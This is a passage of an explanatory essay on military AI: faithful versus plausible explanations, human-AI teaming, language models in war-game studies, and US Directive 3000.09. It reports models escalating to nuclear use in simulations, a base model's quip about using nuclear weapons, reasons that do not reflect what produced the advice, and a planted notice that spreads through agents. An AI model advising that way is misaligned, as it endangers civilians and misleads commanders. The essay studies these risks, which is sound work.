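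This case shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one, which reports what actually determined the output. "It was avoiding the enemy" is plausible because a human player would have that reason. Plausible and faithful explanations are easy to confuse because separate software often produces the explanation. Druce and colleagues, for example, fitted a second, simpler model to the program's behaviour and drew explanations from that model. If the second model is wrong, its explanations will be wrong too, however sensible they sound.

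Investigators can test whether a program's explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause. If a program labels a lorry as a missile launcher and highlights a tube on the lorry's roof, they can edit the tube out of the image and run the program again. If the score hardly changes, the tube was not the main reason. An operator in combat may not have time for this, but it suits an inquiry, where a false explanation can do lasting harm. Developers who believe the explanation may fix how the program handles tubes, declare the error solved and return the program to every unit with the real fault still in it.

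Explanations can also make people trust a system without helping them judge it. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people answer questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Researchers call an explanation "placebic" when it increases trust without conveying useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) discusses the problem and finds that methods for evaluating explanations are often inadequate. If evaluators ask only whether users are satisfied, a placebic explanation may score well.

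In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between approval of the software's strikes and approval of those based on human intelligence. The study's abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation, and it may have been. But participants would also have approved more strikes if the detail had only made the software look competent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to include wrong recommendations and check whether the detail led people to reject more of them.

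An explanation that makes operators equally more likely to accept right and wrong recommendations can still increase the number of correct decisions. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and explanations raise acceptance of right ones from 80% to 90% and of wrong ones from 40% to 50%. Operators then accept nine more right recommendations and one more wrong one. That is a good trade if the software routes fuel lorries, but may be a terrible one if it chooses buildings to bomb.

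Druce and colleagues did get good results using explanations for training. Their participants played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II and could hand some of their troops to an AI that was good in some situations and bad in others. After studying replays with explanations, participants understood better when the AI would fail, and their joint scores improved. The team found no significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version of the experiment was too complicated for people to learn in the hour or so available, which suggests the method will be harder to apply to a real targeting system.

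### Do people and AI do better together?

Adding a person to an AI system often makes its decisions worse. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites a pooled analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them outside the military. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did worse in decision-making tasks and significantly better in tasks that involved creating content, such as text. It outperformed both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI alone, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

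Simple arithmetic helps to explain the last result. An operator who reviews an AI's outputs will correct some errors but also overrule some right answers. The review raises accuracy only if

share of errors corrected × AI's error rate > share of right outputs overruled × AI's accuracy

Suppose an operator corrects 45% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its right outputs. The effect on 100 outputs depends on how good the AI is:

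| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Right outputs overruled | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13.5 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.45 | 4.95 | 94.5% |

An operator who greatly improves the results of a poor system makes those of an excellent one worse. As AI improves, operators must therefore get better at choosing when to intervene, even though they see fewer errors to learn from.

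The bottom row does not justify removing the reviewer. The calculation gives every mistake the same weight, but wrongly attacking a school is far worse than delaying an attack on a depot. In that row the operator still prevents nearly half of the wrong attacks, but also delays or abandons about five right ones. The averages also come from conditions in which researchers knew the right answers. An AI that scored 99% in testing may do much worse in war, and the reviewer may be the only person able to find out.

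### Handlers instead of teammates

These results give some support to Ben Shneiderman's objection that calling a system a "teammate" leads people to expect more than designers can deliver. People usually form a team because they expect to do better together than the best member would alone. Calling the system a tool also has a drawback, because people expect a tool to do only what its user makes it do.

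Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, like people who work with dogs. A handler cannot see how a dog reaches a decision, and the dog may disobey. Handlers manage this by training with the dog for a long time, learning when it is likely to misbehave, and taking responsibility for deciding when to "take off the leash". Wood prefers this model to a comparison with child soldiers, which suggests too much unpredictability and raises other moral problems. He also prefers it to the "centaur", half human and half machine, which obscures the system's ability to act independently of the person.

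Wood thinks trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. Pet owners may trust their own animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood is also sceptical of explanations, because one that users judge wrong may damage trust more than having none. He treats the handler as a starting point, but expects people eventually to regard such systems as collaborators.

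The proposal has a practical advantage in dealing with unexplained errors, because dog handlers expect some behaviour that nobody can explain and plan for it. A handler and dog also train as a pair, so their record shows how the two perform together. Accuracy figures for software alone do not show how it performs with a particular operator.

But a handler's familiarity with software may not last, because retraining may change the system's behavior overnight, while a dog's habits change more slowly. A dog may also show hesitation or fatigue, but a trained model's confidence score can stay high on unfamiliar inputs, so its handler may see no sign of trouble.

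Handlers also need to find out when the system was wrong. If it errs once in 1,000 uses and a handler uses it 20 times a day, an error will occur about once every 50 days. The handler will learn from it only if someone discovers the error and tells them, which often does not happen in war. After the strike at Barisha, the military rejected the survivor's claim, so an operator would have had good reason to count the strike as a success.

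Wood acknowledges some of these limits, noting that familiarity does not always allow owners to predict an animal's behaviour and that some technical knowledge is necessary. He also assumes that armed forces will use only systems that are already predictable enough to be lawful, which leaves the hardest part of the problem to testers. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests another risk, because people with middling familiarity with AI in general were the most willing to change their answers (29%, compared with 22% of the most familiar and 19% of the least). Familiarity with one particular system may work differently, but a few weeks of use will not necessarily make a soldier more discerning.

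### Training, planted errors and time to check

Training on a system's known failures has the most direct support, which comes from the StarCraft experiment. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) recommends teaching operators a system's limits, qualifying them by examination and certifying units regularly. Units should also be recertified after any update that changes the system's behaviour, which would address part of the handler's problem. This training covers only known failures, a weakness also seen with Patriot crews, so instructors should also change conditions without warning and see whether operators notice.

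Planting errors gives operators practice and shows how many they catch. In an emergency-medicine experiment, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), each participant received nine right recommendations and three deliberately wrong ones. The researchers wanted enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust the system. Three errors are too few to assess one person, since someone who catches only half of errors has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. But if 20 operators each receive three, the 60 results give a reasonable estimate of how many errors their unit catches.

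Planted errors may also counteract the complacency that comes from a long run of good results. Airports already use them, with X-ray machines that insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real bags. The method is riskier in weapon systems, where the software must reveal a planted target as soon as the operator has decided and block it from going any further. A planted target could still reach live operations by accident, as test data did at NORAD in 1979, so the method is safest in exercises with no connection to real weapons. Planted errors will also resemble mistakes that somebody has already thought of, so operators who score well may still miss new kinds.

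A third option is to make operators commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this in every round, and many still changed their answers. Nobody in that experiment saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much deciding first helped. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs for a nutrition task in which some participants had to decide first, ask for the AI's suggestion or wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least. If commanders let operators choose their own settings, the operators may therefore switch the protection off.

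Deciding first is practical when an analyst can study an image before the software's labels appear. It is much less practical when a missile will arrive within a minute, or when the software has searched thousands of images that no person will see.

Experiments have not shown how much extra time operators need to check an output. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave participants less time and also hid the aircraft more thoroughly, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

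An operator cannot check something that never reaches the screen, even with unlimited time. Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which options a commander considers. The aircraft experiments did not test this kind of error, since every participant saw every aircraft. A unit can check for it by having analysts examine a random sample of the images the software passed over. If they examine 300 and find nothing the software should have flagged, they can be about 95% confident that it missed something in fewer than 1% of all the images it passed over.

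## Language models as military advisers

Every aircraft in those experiments was either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could check whether each answer was correct. Advice is harder to check. If a language model recommends moving a carrier towards a blockade, a commander who agrees may never learn whether holding back would have worked better.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that the US government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. One of them, Claude, summarises documents inside the Maven Smart System. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Many headquarters may also consult the same few models, so one model's mistake can appear at every headquarters that uses it.

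### Different answers to the same question

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. The software then usually picks a word at random, choosing more likely words more often. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. One different word early in a reply can lead to a different recommendation at the end.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change their answers when given the same prompt again. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers gave eight models each version of every scenario five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts, with rates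 ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The scenarios had no official right answer, but when a model gives conflicting recommendations for the same prompt, at most one of them can be the best.

An officer may not notice that a model gives conflicting advice when asked the same question again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, about half of the officers who ask three times (0.8³ = 51%) will not see that recommendation.

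The variation also makes errors harder to investigate. An image model will usually repeat its mistake on a saved image. But if a language model makes an error in one run out of 20, an investigator must ask the same question 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again. Developers who think they have fixed the error need about as many runs without it to check.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the most likely word each time. This makes the answer to a saved prompt easier to reproduce, but it does not make the advice stable. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for written advice on a crisis and scored how much the replies differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording the prompt at temperature zero, without changing its meaning,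 could alter the advice more than random sampling did. Two officers who phrase the same question differently may therefore get conflicting advice, and each will get the same answer again if they repeat their own wording.

### The war games of 2024

In the first widely discussed experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional nations. In each simulation, the same model controlled all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and non-nuclear violence at 28. They tested five models from three starting situations, running each combination ten times.

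None of the models significantly reduced its score over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario, which began without an attack. About 0.2% of its actions in that scenario were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Its explanation on one occasion was "We have it! Let's use it."

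Companies have long since replaced these models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The design also influenced the results, because the nations had conflicting goals even in the neutral scenario and it took thirty acts of de-escalation to offset one nuclear attack in the score.

Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, to see how much its settings and instructions mattered. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

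The experiment shows that a precaution as simple as a short instruction can more than halve escalation. But a careless instruction may be able to increase it. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that the escalation score does not measure whether a nation achieved its objectives, so a lower score could mean wise restraint or a failure to resist an invasion.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The experts worked in 48 teams. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams, playing 80 games in each set-up. They measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones.

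With GPT-3.5, the simulated teams chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rates, compared with 10 actions with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. Some of the differences were serious. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing (protect American personnel, then the ships, and then avoid escalation) made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. However, a choice that differed from the experts' was not necessarily wrong, because the researchers had designed the game to have no best move.

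The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change what the team did. A commander who asks one model to play a lawyer, an admiral and a diplomat may therefore get the same opinion from all three.

### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

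In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by deliberate choice. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option and the simulation's random accidents escalated it to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions or withdrawal.

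GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and in a typical game it went no further than deploying nuclear weapons as a warning. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and in a typical game it went as far as threatening to destroy cities, or close to it. Testing it only without a deadline would have given a poor idea of how it behaved under time pressure.

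The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so a compromise could not benefit both. Some scenarios also encouraged force. One with a deadline included the words "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Payne accepts that this design cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, GPT-5.2's restraint in the other games shows that the rules did not determine every choice.

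Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, and every model in their study chose nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis answers. Payne's games gave the models more chances to do so, with about 31 choices per game (329 turns × 2 players ÷ 21 games). Even if each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, only about 47% of games would have included one. The rules, the scenarios and having an opponent who could strike first probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, though the studies also used different versions of Claude and Gemini.

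### What a game can show about real advice

Escalation rates from different games are hard to compare because researchers define escalation differently. *AI Arms and Influence* mainly reports nuclear threats and strikes. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight newer models in a game about Greenland, also counts economic pressure and harsher rhetoric.

Changing the prompt can change how much a model escalates. In the Greenland game, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, and much less when it stressed norms. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the country the model was advising, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the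 nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points for any model.

A model's advice can depend on the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models received the same conflict history and had to make only the final move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary. An alliance whose members consult the same model in different languages could therefore get conflicting advice.

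In the same experiment, several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made a choice when the question was a move in an academic game. A game may therefore exaggerate what a model would recommend to a real commander. It may be a better guide to what the model would do in a planning exercise, which is also a game.

Games also limit the answers a model can give. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis prompts, models chose it 12 times out of 64. Across all the topics, models that rejected the list usually combined listed options or attached conditions to them, much as a human adviser might. An armed force will learn more by testing the assistant it plans to use, with its own documents, prompts and deadlines, and including the officers who can reject the advice.

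### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An officer who doubts a recommendation can ask the model to justify it. The reply will usually sound sensible, but the model produces its reasons word by word, as it did its advice, so they are not a record of how it reached the recommendation.

Payne had each model write an assessment and a forecast before it chose a move, so that these could not be excuses for a move it had already written down. They may still have little influence on the move. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately but kept choosing restraint.

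Lamparth and colleagues varied the length of the discussion between simulated advisers. Longer discussions generally led to more aggressive choices, so the text affected the advice. But since the amount of discussion mattered, the arguments in it probably don't fully explain the advice.

An investigator can test the reason a model gives for its advice by removing the relevant fact from the briefing and asking again. This takes many runs because the model's answers vary even when the briefing stays the same. To reliably detect a fall from 60% to 40% in how often a model recommends a strike, an investigator would need about 100 runs with the fact and 100 without it.

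### When three advisers make the same mistake

Asking several models seems an obvious way to catch one model's error. Suppose a commander puts a yes-or-no question to three advisers, each wrong 10% of the time, and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If the advisers always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third advisers add nothing. The table also shows cases in between, in which some of each adviser's errors have a cause that misleads all three:

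| Share of errors with a common cause | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| A quarter | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors also make it less likely that a dissenting adviser will warn the commander. If the advisers' errors are independent, one adviser disagrees in 96% of the cases where the majority is wrong. If half the errors have a common cause, one disagrees in only 13% of such cases, and in the rest the advisers unanimously give the commander the wrong answer.

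Research on real models suggests that shared errors are common. In the test described earlier, models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. These figures do not correspond to the rows of the table, because they leave out questions that only one model got wrong.

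Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made the same mistakes more often. But buyers cannot always tell from the names which models are alike. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement on legal questions, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting better ones may explain part of the gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who did not already know the answer could not tell which model to believe.

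### How one report becomes three

A false statement can also spread when each model works from another's output. Suppose a drone operator reports "No movement at the clinic, possibly evacuated" while the staff and patients are sheltering in the basement.

1. A model that summarises the day's reports writes "clinic evacuated", leaving out the doubt.
2. A planning model reads the summary and proposes attacking a depot next door, because it expects few civilian casualties.
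3. A briefing model reads the summary and the plan, and tells the commander that both indicate the clinic is empty.

The commander now seems to have two documents that support each other, but both depend on one operator's guess. If another unit's software retrieves the briefing the next day, a third document will appear to support them.

Suppose a report like the operator's is right 70% of the time, and the clinic was equally likely to be empty or occupied beforehand. Three independent reports that the clinic was empty would raise the probability that it was empty to about 93%. One report repeated in three documents would leave the probability at 70%.

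An error can spread through a group of language-model "agents" that each do part of a task. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of six common software frameworks for linking agents, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some set-ups that included a reviewer. The tasks were not military, and the test was severe because agents usually have good reason to trust their instructions.

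How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directed the others, an error that started with the central agent reached all of the agents, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

Repetition also made agents more likely to adopt a claim. Xie and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the spread:

chance of adopting the claim in a round = 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

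Here n is the number of agents repeating the claim to another agent, and β is the chance that any one of them passes it on. In a network where all the agents shared their messages, β was about 0.37. An agent therefore had about a 37% chance of adopting the claim if one other agent repeated it, and about a 75% chance if three did, although the evidence was no better. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also warns of systems that treat agreement between agents as evidence that a claim is correct.

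### Models from different makers, source links and human reports

Using models from different makers helps most when the models disagree. In the crisis scenarios, Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models. If two models give opposite advice, a commander learns that the answer depends partly on which model is used, and can ask people to examine the question. Agreement is weaker evidence, and more accurate models tend to share more errors, so this remedy may become less useful as models improve. It also won't help with the clinic if all the models receive the same summary.

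Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers, the models overrated those less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when these matched their own.

Links to source documents address false corroboration more directly, much as sensor labels do for tracks shared between drone boats. In the clinic example, each statement would include the operator's original words, the time and the name of the first source. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends tracking where claims come from.

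Xie and colleagues tested a more elaborate version. Their software split each message into separate claims, recorded each one's source, blocked claims that contradicted confirmed ones, and could check uncertain claims against outside evidence. The software kept the planted falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The test does not show how much of that success came from tracking sources alone.

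Checking every claim takes time, so one setting fully checks only uncertain claims from agents that summarise, combine or decide. A headquarters with few analysts could similarly check the daily summary before the documents that depend on it. Catching an error early also leaves less to undo, because later plans may rely on it.

A link can still lead to an inaccurate source. At Minab, it would have led to a record that listed the school as a military site. An officer in a hurry may also see the link and not open it.

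A separate human reporting line could bring in evidence that has not passed through the models. None of these experiments tested such a line, but the false alarms of 1980 offer some support for it, because officers could compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors. In the clinic example, an analyst would phone the drone operator, or someone near the clinic, and report to the commander without first reading the model's summary. The analyst might learn that "possibly evacuated" meant only that nobody had been outside for an hour.

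Having an analyst check the models' claims takes people and time, so a commander could reserve it for the few claims that would change the decision if they were false. The analyst must also avoid relying on the database that the models used. Otherwise, the analyst could repeat the models' mistake, and the commander may trust it more because it comes from a person.

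## Directive 3000.09 and the rules for testing and reporting

Commanders can decide whether an analyst should check a language model's claims, but American rules make some safeguards compulsory for weapons. The main ones are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version dates from January 2023. It requires testing, training and a way to switch a weapon off, but it does not apply to software that only recommends targets, such as the Maven Smart System.

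### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon can meet this definition even if the operator can override it, so Patriot in automatic mode and the Phalanx gun both appear to qualify. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. A missile that searches for and attacks any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous.

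The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles, or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not apply to an unarmed drone boat, even though such a boat could capsize another vessel.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operations), unless the weapon is exempt. At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will stop, or prompt its operator for input, if it cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. At the second review, they check the testing, the training and the legal advice. They also confirm that somebody is monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause it to fail.

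All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select objects, not people, as targets. Patriot and Phalanx seem to fit that description when crews use them against missiles. The exemption is reasonable because nobody has time to approve each shot in a massed attack, but Patriot was defending against missiles when it killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Weapons that skip the review through an exemption or a waiver must still meet the directive's separate testing rules.

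Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that congressional researchers found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

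Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive in 2023. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". According to Lawfare, some defence leaders had nevertheless treated the earlier version as a bureaucratic barrier. The lack of known reviews could mean that the process deterred developers, that few weapons needed a review, or that officials kept the reviews secret.

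### Testing, retesting and switching off

The directive calls for realistic tests, including tests against an opponent who takes countermeasures, but sets no maximum error rate. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A single limit would make little sense for weapons as different as a radio jammer and a cruise missile. But without a maximum error rate for each weapon, two officials could disagree about whether a weapon had passed the same test.

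Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, to make sure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, such as an extra mode, testers may have to examine how the weapon behaves in that state. This provision suits conventional software well, but retraining a model can alter its response to thousands of inputs without adding a mode, so the amount of retesting depends on what officials consider appropriate.

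The armed service that owns a weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's environment that call for more testing. This is useful for trained models, because moving a weapon from desert to snow can cause distribution shift even if the software stays the same. The weapon needs a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved.

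Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the reviewers must confirm that its developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Developers can give that assurance more easily when they know what caused the behaviour.

The more specific rules on operators require a weapon's controls to show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 lacked that information, or had forgotten it. Commanders and operators must also learn a weapon's limitations under realistic conditions. The underlying technology must be "explainable by relevant personnel", who need not be the operators. An opaque model might therefore comply if its users knew when it worked, even if they could not trace how it produced any single output.

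The directive requires trained operators to have clear procedures for switching functions off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which form part of the directive, also require the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But the directive does not specify how many unexplained errors should take a weapon out of service, or who must warn other units with the same software. A unit could switch off its own weapon and follow every rule while other units kept using identical ones.

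### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with new models, but they could also create more opportunities to loosen them.

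The memorandum aims to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. Few trained models could meet a strict version of that standard, because they tend to fail outside those conditions. The memorandum orders standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. It defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and repairing malfunctions, but its public text never uses the term again.

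Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from quietly changing a model whose weak spots operators have learned. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would also need approval before correcting it or switching the model off.

The provision came after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk.

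If suppliers cannot set limits, more depends on the government's rules, which are not very secure. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that federal law does not clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control.

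### Why target-recommending software falls outside

The directive's main gap comes from its focus on weapons. A program that finds tanks in a video and ranks them for an operator is covered if it is part of a missile system, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes identifying and prioritising targets. If the same program runs in a headquarters and a planner passes its results to a missile crew, it counts as decision support and needs none of the directive's tests. The program could make the same error in either setting, with the same consequences for people near the target.

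Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the exemption rests on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. In their view, the software shapes the decision before a person is involved, by selecting and ranking the targets it presents. They want the directive to require a named person to be accountable for each engagement, a legal review of the software, and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage.

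With 1,000 targets a day, four stages per target and ten minutes for each check, the last requirement would take 667 hours of work a day, or 83 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The American military has enough analysts for that, but a small headquarters probably does not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning. This would help investigators only if the stated reasons had produced the output, which is often doubtful for language models.

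The House of Representatives' defence committee proposed extending the directive to software that can "materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including planning and target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said a traditional planning staff has many specialists who check each other's work, while an AI system may weigh the same factors in a way nobody can follow.

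The case against an extension rests partly on speed. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that greater use of AI had shortened the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also mentioned targeting cycles when he told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Good Morning America, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026). Speed can save lives. If a missile launcher will leave its hiding place in ten minutes, an hour-long check may give it time to fire on a city. A fixed building on a list drawn up years earlier can usually wait, so the rules could allow a faster process only for moving targets.

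Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight of planning software but warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine against unnecessary controls on AI. He expects the Pentagon will find it hard to loosen restrictions promptly as the software improves.

Human approval stops an error only if the approver has the time and evidence to notice it. Others argue that approval is already enough. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, is confident that there is a person in the loop during strikes. He is probably right that people approve them, but people also approved the strike on the school in Minab.

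The volume of strikes makes this harder. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief stated under oath that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows in the Iran war. The military used these workflows to launch more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, about one target every three minutes. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many people may have worked in parallel and some may have prepared targets earlier.

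The strongest practical objection to a broad rule is that it could overwhelm the reviewers. Analysts use AI for many tasks with little direct influence on a strike, and developers may update the models every few weeks. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not approve each update. Putting decision-support software under the same rules as semi-autonomous weapons, which need testing and operator training but no senior review, would avoid this problem and close most of the gap at a moderate cost.

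Extending the directive to decision-support software would not by itself extend the duty to monitor "data inputs", the clause most relevant to outdated target records. That duty applies only to weapons that go through senior review, so the Pentagon would have to add it for the software separately. An extension also would not guarantee careful approval, because the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them.

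### What a test can prove

Extending the testing rules would be worth most if the tests could show that a system rarely makes serious errors. Suppose a system has the same chance p of an error in every trial. The chance that it completes n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. For low error rates, this leads to a simple rule:

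highest error rate not ruled out ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without an error

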